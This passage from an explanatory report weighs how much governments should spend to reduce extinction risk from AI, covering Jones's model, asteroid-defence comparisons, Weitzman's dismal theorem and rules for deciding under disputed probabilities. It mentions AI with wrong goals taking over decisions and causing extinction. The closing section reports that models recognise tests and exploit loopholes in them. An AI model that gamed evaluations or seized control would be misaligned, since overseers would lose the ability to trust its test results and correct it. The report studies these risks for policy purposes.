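| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| Life worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
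| Danger comes after 5 years | 16.9% | 0.78% |
| Danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |

The best budget is lower than the baseline if spending is less effective, because much of it is wasted, and also if spending is more effective, because a smaller amount is enough.

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with random inputs. The initial risk ranged from 0% to 2%, the share of that risk that could be removed from 0% to 100%, and the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million. The optimal level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of the runs and zero in 33.1%, so fewer than 2% of the runs fell in between. When he raised the maximum initial risk to 10%, the average rose to 20.7% and the share of runs with zero spending fell to 12.8%.

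The 65.1% depends on Jones's choice to give every value in each range equal weight, which made a risk of 1.9% as likely as a risk of 0.1%. It is therefore not the probability that spending 1% of GDP is right. Someone who thought the risk was probably close to zero would get many more runs in which spending nothing was best.

### When the best budget is zero

Spending nothing is best if even the first dollar costs more well-being than it brings. Jones shows that this happens, approximately, when

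ξ × T × W < 1.

Here ξ is the fraction of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate, T is the number of years until the danger comes, and W is what people would pay to eliminate all of the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. In the baseline, half of a 1% risk is removable and a life is worth about 120 years of consumption by the time the danger comes, so W is 0.6. The product ξTW is then 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, which is above 1. The best budget falls to zero if money is five times less effective, which lowers the product to 0.6, or if the initial risk is 0.1%, which lowers it to 0.3.

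Recommended spending rises abruptly from zero as the initial risk increases. With the other baseline inputs unchanged, the exact version of the condition gives zero for any initial risk below about 0.24%. At 0.3%, the recommended amount is already about 2.7% of GDP. If two advisers disagreed only about whether the risk was 0.2% or 0.3%, one would recommend spending nothing and the other about $800 billion a year.

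Part of the reason is that early spending achieves little on the baseline curve, where the first $100 billion would eliminate only about 0.2% of the removable risk. In practice, a few inexpensive measures might eliminate much more, since the first tests often catch the most obvious faults. Some spending would then be worthwhile even if the risk was far below 0.24%, although the best total might also be much smaller than 15.8%.

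### Is extinction the sum of individual deaths?

The model prices extinction by adding up what each living person would pay to survive. In *Existential AI risk*, a reply to Jones, Chevalier (2025) notes that other researchers have made the same assumption but it may not match what societies are willing to pay. People might care less about everyone dying together than about the same number of separate deaths. Some philosophers doubt that extinction would be bad.

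There are also reasons to think the sum is too low. It leaves out people who have not been born. When Jones adds one future generation the size of the present population, and values each of its lives at twice the remaining life of an average American today, optimal spending rises from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) adds that humanity may be less willing to risk extinction than individuals are to risk their own deaths, because having children makes up for some individual deaths but can't make up for the death of everyone.

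The value of future lives could easily dominate the calculation. Longtermists, who are particularly concerned with humanity's distant future, often argue that extinction would prevent an enormous number of good lives. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, object that a democracy could not act on this argument. It would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today for minuscule reductions in risk, and voters would remove a government that demanded them. They prefer to count mainly the people alive now, valuing their lives at the figures governments already use for road and factory safety. That seems the better basis for a public budget, since people would pay only for their own safety, at the usual rate.

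### A price taken from much smaller risks

The usual rate comes from small risks, however, and a 1% risk is ten times the largest yearly cut in risk that EPA's rules typically make. Martin and Pindyck (2020) warn in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* that people might pay much more than this rate to avoid a large chance of death, and that the value of one life can't necessarily be multiplied across a whole population. At $10 million each, 340 million Americans would be worth $3.4 quadrillion, which is more than 100 years of American GDP and more than any country could pay to prevent its own extinction.

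This is a good objection to the simplest version of the argument, in which each person would pay $100,000 to remove a 1% risk. That is more than the $85,000 the United States produces per person in a year, although people could spread the payment over a decade or more.

It is a smaller problem for the full model, in which nobody can spend more than their income and each dollar given up makes the next one harder to spare. Without that second effect, the baseline budget would be about 21% of GDP instead of 15.8%. The full model's budget is still 8.3% of GDP if a life is valued at only $5 million.

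Martin and Pindyck themselves accept the standard value when analysing pandemics, because even a severe pandemic gives each person only a small chance of dying. They find that avoiding major pandemics would be worth more than 10% of consumption every year. A 1% risk of extinction is also small for each person, so the standard value is probably a tolerable guide to that risk. It would be a much worse guide to the 10% or 50% risks that some AI researchers expect.

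### What governments pay to stop asteroids

Chevalier agrees that society should invest significantly in reducing the risk from AI. But she compares the price in the model with what governments have paid to reduce another extinction risk, asteroid impacts. In 2005 the US Congress told NASA to find at least 90% of the near-Earth objects 140 metres or more across by 2020, but at first provided little money. Serious work on deflecting asteroids began in 2015, when the government funded a test mission called DART, which changed the path of a harmless asteroid in 2022.

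She puts the yearly chance of an impact that could threaten civilisation at 1 in 700,000, and the chance of a smaller one that could destroy a city at 1 in 20,000. The United States covers about 2% of the Earth's surface, so about 2% of the smaller impacts would hit it. Adding that risk to the risk of a larger impact gives the country a total yearly risk of about 2.4 in a million.

Chevalier guesses that the American programme has halved this risk. If so, over ten years it would lower each American's risk of death by 1.2 in 100,000, preventing about 4,100 expected deaths among 340 million people. She generously puts the cost at $3 billion, or about $0.75 million per life. That is about a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones uses for people who will be ten years older when the danger comes.

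She calculated her figure as if a city-destroying asteroid would kill everyone in the country. If we count only impacts that threaten civilisation, the cost per life rises to about $1.2 million, still far below $7.5 million.

A low cost per life shows that people place a low value on preventing extinction only if the government could have bought more protection at the same price and chose not to. Otherwise, asteroid defence may just have been a bargain. Similarly, a charity's ability to save a life for $5,000 doesn't show that a life is worth only $5,000. Chevalier therefore assumes constant returns, but a second mission like DART would probably not halve the risk again. She acknowledges that returns may be worse, and that the mission may have worked better than its planners expected.

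The comparison with asteroid defence is better evidence about politics. In a 2023 survey that Chevalier cites, 60% of American adults gave asteroid defence the highest priority for NASA, and only 9% thought NASA should not work on it. Yet Congress took ten years to fund serious work on this well-understood danger. Voters would find it even harder to judge whether a government was spending enough on AI, where experts disagree about both the danger and the remedy. In September 2025, when Chevalier wrote, American leaders were maintaining funding for planetary defence in the 2026 budget while cutting spending on AI risk.

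### Protection that every country shares

During the pandemic, people who stayed at home mostly protected themselves, and governments could give vaccines to their own citizens first. But a country that prevents extinction protects everyone, including countries that paid nothing. Chevalier estimates that Europe spends about half as much per person on asteroid defence as the United States, and that other countries spend almost nothing.

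She expects the problem to be worse for AI, because AI brings large and immediate profits. If rich countries pay for safety research, others can use the results for free. If the United States instead slows its own AI development, other countries may speed up theirs to take advantage, which would raise the risk again. Asteroid defence offers a more hopeful precedent. Europe designed its Hera mission to study the results of DART, and American scientists are taking part.

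Shulman and Thornley's figures show how much cooperation could matter. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people, out of a world population of less than 9 billion. Lowering the chance of this by 0.1 percentage points therefore lowers each American's risk of death by at least 0.055 points, which saves 181,500 American lives on average. At a cautious $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. If the benefit comes only after ten years, discounting it at 7% a year makes it worth $646 billion today.

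A programme that achieved this for $1 trillion would therefore not be worthwhile for the United States alone, but it would be for a group of countries that shared the cost, because their citizens would benefit too.

Shulman and Thornley think a cheaper programme is available. They list measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade, and judge that together these would lower the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. The benefit to Americans alive today would alone be about $517 billion. Under their preferred assumptions, which include a reduction of 0.5 percentage points, the full benefit is more than 20 times the cost.

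Shulman and Thornley's figure of 0.1 points is a judgment. They ask readers to imagine a huge number of worlds that fit what we know about ours, and claim that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. On their cautious assumptions, the programme breaks even if it reduces the risk by about 0.06 points, which leaves little room for error. The margin is wider if the discount rate is lower or a life is worth more.

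Shulman and Thornley also assume that spending lowers the risk far more than Jones assumes it does. On his baseline curve, $400 billion would lower it by less than 0.005 percentage points, about a twentieth of what they expect. His budget is still much larger, because he looks for the point at which spending should stop, while they ask only whether a particular list of measures is worth buying.

At most $10 billion of that programme would go to AI and most of the rest to pandemic measures, so the programme could be excellent value even if the AI money achieved nothing. The case for the pandemic measures also doesn't depend on an estimate of the chance of extinction. Shulman and Thornley argue that another pandemic like Covid-19 would cost the United States about $16 trillion, and that preventing such pandemics would by itself justify the expense. AI developers have no comparable record of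 past disasters to cite.

### How much risk to accept for faster growth

Jones takes it for granted that people will build advanced AI. Growiec and Prettner also ask whether they should. They compare an economy that humans control, which grows by 1.75% a year, with one in which AI takes over the important decisions and growth reaches 30%. In the second economy, there is a probability p that the AI has the wrong goals and everyone dies immediately. If W₀ is total well-being in the first economy, and W₁ is total well-being in the second when nothing goes wrong, the highest acceptable risk is

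p = 1 − W₀/W₁.

In the main case, this comes to 0.28%. The result depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer, which economists measure with the coefficient of relative risk aversion.

| Coefficient of relative risk aversion | Highest acceptable risk of extinction |
|---|---|
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 (main case) | 0.28% |
| 2 | about 0.001% |

When the coefficient is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, so very fast growth is worth a large risk of extinction. When it is above 1, well-being has an upper limit, so people who already live well would gain little from enormous wealth compared with what they would lose if humanity went extinct.

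The 0.28% figure also depends on the level of consumption at which life is no better than death. Growiec and Prettner set this level at bare subsistence, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times as much. If people consumed only 100 times the subsistence level, the same formula would give an acceptable risk of about 6%. The 0.28% figure is therefore too sensitive to its assumptions to use as a safety standard.

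Growiec and Prettner calculate that, if nobody can stop the development of AI, people should be willing to give up 87.5% of their consumption, every year and forever, to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. To remove a 1% risk of immediate extinction and a further 1% risk 50 years later, they should be willing to give up about 25%. Both figures use a coefficient of 1, and people would be willing to give up more if it were higher.

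These percentages are the most that a guarantee of safety would be worth, but no such guarantee exists. In the baseline of the Jones model, even unlimited spending would remove only half the risk. Growiec and Prettner call current underinvestment in AI safety "colossal", but that follows only if extra spending would make AI substantially safer, which their calculations don't cover.

### Several catastrophes at once

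A government that budgeted separately for AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change might find that each budget was worth the cost but that together they took most of the country's income. Martin and Pindyck (2015) show in *Averting Catastrophes* why it should consider these risks together.

In their example, two catastrophes will certainly happen at a future date, and each will halve consumption. People can avert either one by giving up a fraction of their consumption both now and at that date. If only one catastrophe were coming, they would give up as much as 33% to avert it. With both coming, they would give up as much as 40% to avert just one, because they expect the other to make them poorer and so value what is left more highly. But they would give up at most 60% to avert both, which is less than the 80% they would give up if the two amounts simply added.

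Now suppose that averting each catastrophe costs 35%. Each project looks worthwhile on its own, since 35% is less than 40%. But once people have paid for the first, the second is worth only 33% of what they have left, so they should avert one catastrophe and accept the other.

Starting with the most serious threat can also be a mistake. Martin and Pindyck give an example with three catastrophes, in which averting the first has by far the largest benefit compared with its cost. The best plan is still to avert only the other two, because once people have paid for those, averting the first is no longer worth its cost. Averting all three would be better than averting only the first.

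Ordinary cost-benefit analysis works when projects are small compared with the economy and there are not too many of them. The programme that Shulman and Thornley propose would cost about 0.13% of American GDP a year, so a government can judge it separately, but it can't judge a budget of 15.8% that way.

Other threats that might kill everyone also make surviving AI less valuable, because people would then expect fewer years of life. A catastrophe that leaves survivors poorer has the opposite effect, because it makes avoiding further losses more important. Jones suggests including the other extinction risks by discounting the future more heavily, and thinks they are probably too small to change his results much.

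### Whether money can reduce the risk

All of these budgets assume that spending makes extinction less likely. DT Next's *Future-proofing*, a 2025 *New York Times* column, notes that Jones doesn't suggest how to spend the roughly $300 billion a year that 1% of American GDP would provide. Joshua Gans, an economist who attended the conference where Jones presented the work, thinks the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligent AI is to slow AI progress dramatically. He is sure this won't happen, because AI is too valuable.

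Gans probably overstates the case, since AI companies have fixed dangerous problems that testers found. But nobody has shown how much these fixes lower the chance of extinction. If slowing down is the only method that works, the main loss is the benefit people forgo while they wait for better AI. The model can count lost output as spending, as Jones did for Covid, but it takes future income as given and so omits any growth lost to a slowdown.

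In his conference slides, Jones asked which measures would be effective, and mentioned slowing down to invest in safety research and focusing on narrower AI for uses such as medicine. He also gave a lower figure, saying it was easy to justify spending a third of 1% of GDP, or about $100 billion a year.

Actual spending is much lower. DT Next reports an estimate of a little over $100 million worldwide in 2024, but this came from grant databases. If Anthropic's July 2026 figures were typical, its safety work alone may use about $1.2 billion of compute a year, though only some of that work concerns extinction.

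A government that accepted the $100 billion figure still would not know how much of it to spend on assurance, because spending in the model includes anything that lowers the probability of extinction, such as a better training method, a test or a pause. Shulman and Thornley likewise give a single figure for AI safety and governance.

As with the triage test, the right share to spend on assurance depends on what people would do with the results. Suppose a new system has a 1% chance of causing extinction, and a test would catch half of dangerous systems. If developers always abandoned a system that failed, the test would lower the risk to 0.5%, the same reduction that unlimited spending achieves in the baseline model. If they abandoned only one in ten of the systems that failed, the risk would be 0.95%.

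## Deciding when nobody knows the probability

Jones's budgets for preventing extinction depend on an assumed probability, and nobody has enough evidence to estimate it precisely. A government that has to decide anyway can try to combine experts' estimates or use a method that doesn't need a single probability.

### Small, disputed and unknown risks

The probability of a rare event can still be well established. If 30 out of 3 million similar pumps burst in a typical year, an engineer can put a pump's yearly risk of bursting at one in 100,000 and multiply it by the cost of a burst to get the expected loss. This works well because the engineer has a long record of similar pumps.

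A risk is disputed when people can defend different probabilities. Suppose one engineer puts the chance of a serious flaw in the triage system at 0.1%, because similar systems have worked well, and another puts it at 10%, because this one uses a new kind of model. The expected loss is $200,000 by the first estimate and $20 million by the second. More evidence might show which engineer is right.

Under deep uncertainty, the evidence doesn't support any single probability. If both engineers admitted they were guessing and could just as easily defend a figure ten times higher or lower, the hospital would learn very little from their disagreement. The chance of a catastrophe from advanced AI has features of both cases. Researchers give reasons for their estimates, but they have no record of past AI catastrophes to check them against.

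### How far apart the estimates lie

Published estimates of the probability run from zero to well above 50%. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) analyses the answers 1,321 AI researchers gave to a 2023 survey. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) contains newer forecasts, which a panel of AI experts made in May and June 2026. The University of Queensland (2026) reports experts' ratings of 24 kinds of AI risk. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) collects some of the highest personal estimates.

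| Who | What they estimated | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, no date | Median 5%; middle 90% of answers from 0% to 70% |
| Expert panel, if AI progress is slow | AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of people, by 2100 | Median 2% |
| Expert panel, if AI progress is rapid | The same | Median 10% |
| Experts on 24 AI risks | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or global collapse of democracy and civil rights, if nobody acts for five years | Above 10% for 18 of the risks |
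| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI | Human extinction, no date | About 50% |
| Marcus Williams of OpenAI, as reported | Human extinction within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | 70% |

Some of the spread isn't disagreement, because the figures are for different outcomes. A disaster that kills a million people is far more likely than one that kills everyone. But estimates of extinction alone also vary widely. A senior Anthropic researcher puts the chance that AI "could kill all humans" above 10%, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026), while many of the researchers surveyed in 2023 gave figures close to zero.

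Part of the disagreement is about how fast AI will advance. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to imagine two versions of 2030, one in which AI is a capable assistant and one in which it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks. The median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 was 0.08% in the slow version and 1% in the fast one. Governments can watch how quickly AI improves, so they can settle this part of the dispute before the rest.

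On smaller disasters, the panel's experts also nearly agreed with forecasters who have strong track records. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median forecaster gave 70%.

### Why averaging is contested

The median estimate in the 2023 survey was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. A budget proportional to expected loss would be more than three times as large if it were based on the mean rather than the median.

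A good argument for using the mean is that it is the correct probability for an expected-loss calculation if the decision-maker thinks each researcher is equally likely to have the right probability. The median does not reflect how high the answers above it are. If everyone above the median doubled their estimate, the median would stay at 5%.

But that argument assumes the researchers are independent and equally reliable, and nobody knows how reliable any of them is. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that experts have no track record of predicting highly general AI, and that the wording of a survey can change its results drastically. Median dates for human-level AI differed by more than 69 years depending on whether researchers were asked about the automation of labour or about machines that do most jobs as well as a typical person.

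More opinions don't help if they come from the same sources. Kauk asked 241 language models the survey's question, and their median answer was 10%. The models' answers varied a fifth as much as the researchers' did, but this agreement is weak evidence about the risk, because the models have probably learned from published polls. They mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters in 18% of their explanations.

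Whether to buy a test can depend on how you average the estimates. The two engineers' estimates of 0.1% and 10% have an ordinary mean of 5.05%, which makes the triage test worth $6.2 million. Some forecasters prefer the geometric mean, which for two figures is the square root of their product. Here it is 1%, and at that probability the test is worth nothing.

An average also hides the disagreement behind it. Jones's simulations, with their equal weights, had a similar weakness.

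### When the expected loss has no limit

The economist Martin Weitzman showed in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that an expected-loss calculation can fail to produce a number, a result he called the dismal theorem.

The expected loss is finite only if extreme losses become improbable fast enough as they get larger. Suppose there is a 10% chance of losing $1 billion, a 1% chance of losing $10 billion, a 0.1% chance of losing $100 billion, and so on forever. Each possibility adds $100 million to the expected loss, so the total has no limit. If each loss were instead 100 times less likely than the one before, the possibilities would add $100 million, $10 million, $1 million and so on, and the total would be about $111 million.

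A distribution has a "fat tail" when the probability of outcomes falls slowly as they become more extreme. Weitzman explained why catastrophes tend to have fat tails even when the underlying process does not.

He considers how much people will consume in the distant future. Let C be that amount as a fraction of today's, and let y be its logarithm, so that a collapse in consumption makes y very negative. The value today of guaranteeing people one extra unit of consumption in the future is

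β × E[C^(−η)] = β ∫ e^(−ηy) f(y) dy.

Here β discounts the future, f(y) describes how likely each outcome is, and η is the coefficient of relative risk aversion. When η is 2, an extra dollar is worth 100 times as much to people whose consumption has fallen to a tenth of today's level, and 10,000 times as much if it has fallen to a hundredth.

If economists knew that y followed a bell curve and knew its width, the value would be finite, because as collapses became more severe, their probability would shrink faster than the value of an extra dollar grew.

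In practice they have to estimate the width from limited data. After n observations, many widths remain possible, including very large ones. Averaging over all of them gives a curve that looks almost the same in the middle but has fatter tails, where the probability falls only as a power of y:

f(y) is roughly proportional to |y|^(−(n + k)).

The constant k stands for what people knew before they had any data. The value of an extra dollar rises exponentially as y falls, and exponential growth eventually outpaces any power. The integral is therefore infinite, however many observations there are.

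Weitzman didn't mean that society should spend an infinite amount, and he made the answer finite by assuming that people die if consumption falls below a minimum. He linked that minimum to a value for civilisation as a whole, similar to the value of a statistical life. If that value is about 100 times yearly consumption per person, the minimum is about 1% of today's consumption, and if it is 1,000 times, the minimum is about 0.1%. As the value placed on civilisation rises, the answer rises without limit. Nobody can calculate how much to spend without first choosing that value, and nobody knows how to measure it.

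In Weitzman's model, poor evidence about a risk makes the tail of the probability distribution fatter, so the risk deserves more attention. People tend to do the opposite and ignore a tiny probability when the evidence for it is poor.

The theorem doesn't apply when something limits the total loss. A triage system can't kill more patients than it treats, so the hospital's expected loss is finite even if the probability is uncertain. The loss from extinction is also limited if each life has a fixed value. At $10 million each, 8 billion lives come to $80 quadrillion. Including future generations removes that limit or makes it depend on a guess about how many people will ever live.

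### Nordhaus's reply

William Nordhaus, a Yale economist known for his models of climate policy, accepted the mathematics but concluded in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that it applies only under limited conditions. He examined those conditions in more detail in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010).

He illustrates the problem with building rules in an earthquake zone. Planners might first consider only earthquakes with at least a 1% chance each year, and ban buildings within 100 metres of the fault. They could then repeat the analysis with rarer and larger earthquakes. Usually the best distance soon stops changing. Sometimes it changes a good deal before it settles, so rare earthquakes matter, but planners can still find a best distance. Under the conditions of the dismal theorem, the calculated distance would grow without limit, to 200, 400, then 1,000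 metres, so no distance would be best.

Nordhaus uses a simpler model to show that fat tails alone don't cause this. Let α measure aversion to risk, as η does in Weitzman's model, and let the likelihood of very low consumption c be proportional to c^k, so that a smaller k means a fatter tail. For α above 1, expected well-being is finite whenever

α < k + 2.

The expected value is finite when α is 2.5 and k is 1.5, but not when α is 3.5 and k is 1. For it not to be finite, the tail must be very fat or people must be very averse to risk.

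Nordhaus also objects that Weitzman's formula gives zero consumption a value of minus infinity. Under the formula, society should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of an impact were 1 in 10^20. Real societies accept tiny risks of ruin when removing them would be extremely expensive. McKitrick's *Cheering Up the Dismal Theorem* similarly traces the infinite willingness to pay to a mathematical curiosity in the pricing formula.

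Weitzman had anticipated this kind of objection. Anyone can remove the infinity by setting a lower limit on consumption or cutting off the tail, but the answer then depends on where they set the limit. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the particular mathematics. That seems the right way to read him, because the answer is still sensitive to an arbitrary limit once the infinity produced by the formula is gone.

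Nordhaus's evidence from history carries over poorly to AI because AI researchers have no comparable record. He examined two databases of past economic disasters and found that their tails weren't fat enough for the theorem to apply. He also used evidence about ancient climates to put an upper bound on how strongly temperatures respond to greenhouse gases.

His point about policy applies better to AI. The theorem describes a loss but doesn't include any action that could reduce it. If nothing could deflect the largest asteroids, the damage they could do would have no bearing on how much to spend on deflection. Similarly, a possible AI catastrophe can be unlimited in size without justifying an unlimited testing budget, because testing may do nothing about the worst cases.

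### Choosing by the worst case

If no single probability is defensible, a decision-maker can work with a set of them. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave the best-known rule of this kind in 1989. Let P be the set of probabilities that someone is willing to take seriously. For each action, they calculate the expected payoff under every probability in P and note the lowest. They then choose the action whose lowest expected payoff is highest:

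choose a to maximise min over p in P of Eₚ[u(a)].

Suppose the hospital treats both engineers' estimates as plausible, so the chance of a flaw is either 0.1% or 10%. The triage test costs $9 million, and the hospital would cancel the system if the system failed the test. The last column of the table uses another rule, least maximum regret.

| Choice | Expected payoff at 0.1% | Expected payoff at 10% | Lowest payoff | Largest regret |
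|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy untested | $39.8 million | $16.0 million | $16.0 million | $5.2 million |
| Test first | $28.9 million | $21.2 million | $21.2 million | $10.8 million |
| Do not deploy | $0 | $0 | $0 | $39.8 million |

The worst-case rule favours testing, because testing has the highest figure in the "lowest payoff" column, $21.2 million. Under this rule, the hospital acts as if it knew the chance of a flaw was 10%, and would pay up to $14.2 million for the test.

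The rule's main fault is that the most pessimistic probability in the set determines its answer. If a third engineer persuaded the hospital to include 50%, the lowest payoff from testing would fall to a loss of $10 million, and under the rule the hospital would abandon the system. The 0.1% estimate would not affect the decision, even if most engineers agreed with it. The rule also doesn't specify which probabilities belong in the set, although that choice largely determines the answer.

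### Choosing by the least regret

Regret is the gap between what an action is expected to bring and what the best action would have brought. The statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951 that people could choose the action whose largest possible regret is smallest. The economist Charles Manski has since developed this approach for public policy, where data often leave a range of probabilities open. In symbols,

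choose a to minimise max over p in P of { maxᵦ Eₚ[u(b)] − Eₚ[u(a)] },

where b runs over all the available actions.

If the chance of a flaw is 0.1%, deploying untested is best, and a hospital that tests gives up $10.8 million. If the chance is 10%, testing is best, and a hospital that deploys untested gives up $5.2 million. Deploying untested therefore has the smallest maximum regret, so a hospital following this rule would not buy the test, although it would under the worst-case rule.

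Under the least-regret rule, the test is worth buying for up to $6.2 million, the same limit as under the ordinary average of the two probabilities. This is because the rule weighs the mistake of testing a safe system against the mistake of not testing a dangerous one, whereas the worst-case rule counts only the danger.

Manski has also shown that dividing people between options can be the best choice under this rule. Suppose a health service has 100 similar hospitals and can either deploy or refuse the system at each one, and the chance of a flaw is either 0.1% or 30%. The maximum regret per hospital is $32 million if the service deploys everywhere and $39.8 million if it refuses everywhere. Deploying in 55 hospitals lowers the maximum to an average of about $18 million per hospital, and the service can learn from those hospitals before deciding about the rest. Gan used a least-regret rule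 to choose constant shares of compute for safety research.

The rule's main fault is that adding an option nobody chooses can change the decision. Suppose the original hospital could also pay $12 million for a rebuild that was certain to remove any flaw. Rebuilding is worth $28 million at either probability, which raises the best available payoff at 10%. The largest regret from deploying untested therefore rises from $5.2 million to $12 million. The largest regret is $11.8 million for rebuilding and $10.8 million for testing, so the hospital switches from deploying untested to testing.

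Someone could manipulate the least-regret rule by adding or removing options until it gives the result they want. Even so, it seems the better rule for most assurance budgets, because it counts the losses from excessive caution. The worst-case rule is easier to defend when the harm is irreversible and real evidence supports the most pessimistic probability.

### The precautionary principle

Governments have written the precautionary principle into environmental agreements. The Rio Declaration of 1992, for example, says that when damage could be serious or irreversible, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures to prevent it. Stronger versions of the principle forbid a technology until whoever wants to introduce it has shown that it is safe.

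To apply the Rio version of the precautionary principle, officials ask whether the possible harm is serious or irreversible and whether they have reasonable grounds for concern. If so, they act before the evidence is complete and revise the measure as they learn more. Officials can use this principle against an AI developer who argues that nobody has proved its system dangerous. But they can't use it to set a budget, because they still have to work out which measures are cost-effective.

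The strong version has a worse problem, because refusing a technology can also do serious harm. If the $40 million benefit of a sound triage system came from saving four lives, a hospital that refused it would let four patients die whenever the system was sound. A rule against taking any unproven risk would forbid both deploying the system and leaving patients without it. Weitzman described his theorem as a "generalized precautionary principle" and asked whether it would "freeze all progress if taken too literally".

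### Tiny probabilities of vast harm

Critics of spending on remote risks object that the argument for it could justify almost any expense. Someone who wanted a billion dollars could describe a disaster so large that even a tiny chance of preventing it would be worth that much.

One reply, which Nordhaus suggests, is to treat the loss as large but finite, so that it can't justify unlimited spending. If extinction costs $80 quadrillion, lowering its probability by one in a billion is worth $80 million, and lowering it by one in a trillion is worth $80,000. Complete protection from Nordhaus's asteroid, which has a probability of 1 in 10^20, would be worth less than a tenth of a cent.

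Reasoning from unlimited stakes can support recklessness as well as caution. Growiec and Prettner calculate that faster growth justifies a large risk of extinction only when well-being can rise without limit. Anyone who argues for more safety spending because the stakes are unlimited has to explain why unlimited benefits shouldn't count too.

Another approach is to ignore any probability below a cut-off, such as one in a million. People often do this, but the result depends on how officials divide up the risks. If 1,000 AI products each had an independent one in 2 million chance of causing a catastrophe, a regulator using that cut-off would ignore every one of them, though the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about one in 2,000.

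It also helps to ask what evidence there is that the spending would reduce the harm. A person can invent a story in which an extra safety test prevents a disaster, and another in which it causes one, for example by revealing a dangerous method that someone then leaks. Without evidence for either story, there is no reason to count only the first.

The objection is weaker against spending on AI safety than it first appears. Even the expert panel's forecast for 2030 under slow progress is 0.08%, or about one in 1,250, and people insure their homes against smaller risks. The weaker part of the case for spending is usually the claim that a given measure would reduce the risk. If the measure has only a small probability of working, that probability deserves as much scrutiny as the risk itself.

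### Asking how likely the harm must be

An analyst can use break-even analysis without choosing a probability in advance. The analyst calculates how likely the harm would have to be for a measure to pay for itself, then judges whether the true probability is plausibly higher. This applies the idea of HM Treasury's switching value to a probability. The White House's guidance on regulation has long recommended break-even analysis when agencies can't put numbers on a rule's benefits. The US Department of Homeland Security has used it for rules against terrorism, where nobody can say how likely the next attack is.

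In the simplest case, a measure costs C and prevents a share r of a loss L. It breaks even at a probability of

p* = C / (r × L).

For the triage system, the analyst also has to allow for false alarms. Suppose its harm were a hundred times larger, so that a flaw would kill 2,000 people, a loss of $20 billion. With a flaw probability of p, the test is worth

0.80 × $20 billion × p − 0.05 × $40 million × (1 − p),

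as long as the hospital would otherwise deploy the system. At a probability of 0.1%, this comes to about $14 million, whereas with the original harm the test was worth nothing at that probability. A $5 million test pays once the probability exceeds about 0.044%, or 1 in 2,300.

There is also an upper limit. When a flaw is likely enough, the hospital should reject the system without paying for a test.

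| Loss from a flawed system | $5 million test pays above | Better to reject the system above |
|---|---|---|
| $200 million | 4.3%, or 1 in 23 | 42% |
| $20 billion | 0.044%, or 1 in 2,300 | 0.82%, or 1 in 120 |

Break-even analysis is most useful when the threshold falls outside the range of disagreement. With a $200 million loss, the 4.3% threshold is between the two engineers' estimates of 0.1% and 10%, so they disagree about whether to buy the test. With a $20 billion loss, both estimates are above the threshold of 0.044%. The first engineer would test the system and the second would reject it, but they agree that the hospital shouldn't deploy it untested.

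The method can also apply to the much larger risks that the Forecasting Research Institute asked about. A catastrophe that killed 10% of Americans would kill 34 million people, a loss of $340 trillion at $10 million per life. A $10 billion programme would break even if it lowered the probability of such a catastrophe by about 0.003 percentage points. That is roughly 4% of the panel's estimate for 2030 if AI progress is slow (0.08%), and 0.3% of its estimate if progress is rapid (1%). Someone deciding on the programme could leave open which estimate applies and focus on whether the programme would remove at least 4% of the risk.

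The answer to that may be just as uncertain. Break-even analysis also doesn't show that a measure is the best use of the money, since a cheaper one might achieve the same reduction. The threshold is also only as accurate as the estimate of the loss. If the flawed triage system would cost $2 billion, the $5 million test would break even at a probability of about 0.44%.

### When uncertainty is a reason to test

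When the probability is uncertain, a test is valuable if the plausible values call for different actions. Suppose no triage test exists, but a study could show which of two engineers is right about the original system, and the hospital gives them equal weight. If they say 0.1% and 10%, the study is worth nothing, because the hospital should deploy the system in either case. If they say 0.1% and 30%, the study is worth $16 million, because 30% is above the one-in-six threshold at which the hospital should refuse the system. Both values come from the same value-of-information formula, applied here to the engineers' disagreement.

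Waiting for better evidence has risks, however, and a test that takes two years is little help with a decision due in six months. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act too early may lock in measures that don't work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

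Some tests can't reduce the uncertainty. If a test fails 5% of flawed systems and 5% of sound ones, its result doesn't change the probability of a flaw, and neither does running it a thousand times. Srivastava and Sah argue that two AI systems with identical results may still differ in how they would handle unfamiliar conditions, and that more data of the same kind can't always reveal the difference.

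Estimating how likely a test is to catch a flaw in an AI system is getting harder, because models can recognise tests and, as Bengio and colleagues report, exploit loopholes in them more often than before. That probability may be as uncertain as the probability of the flaw itself.

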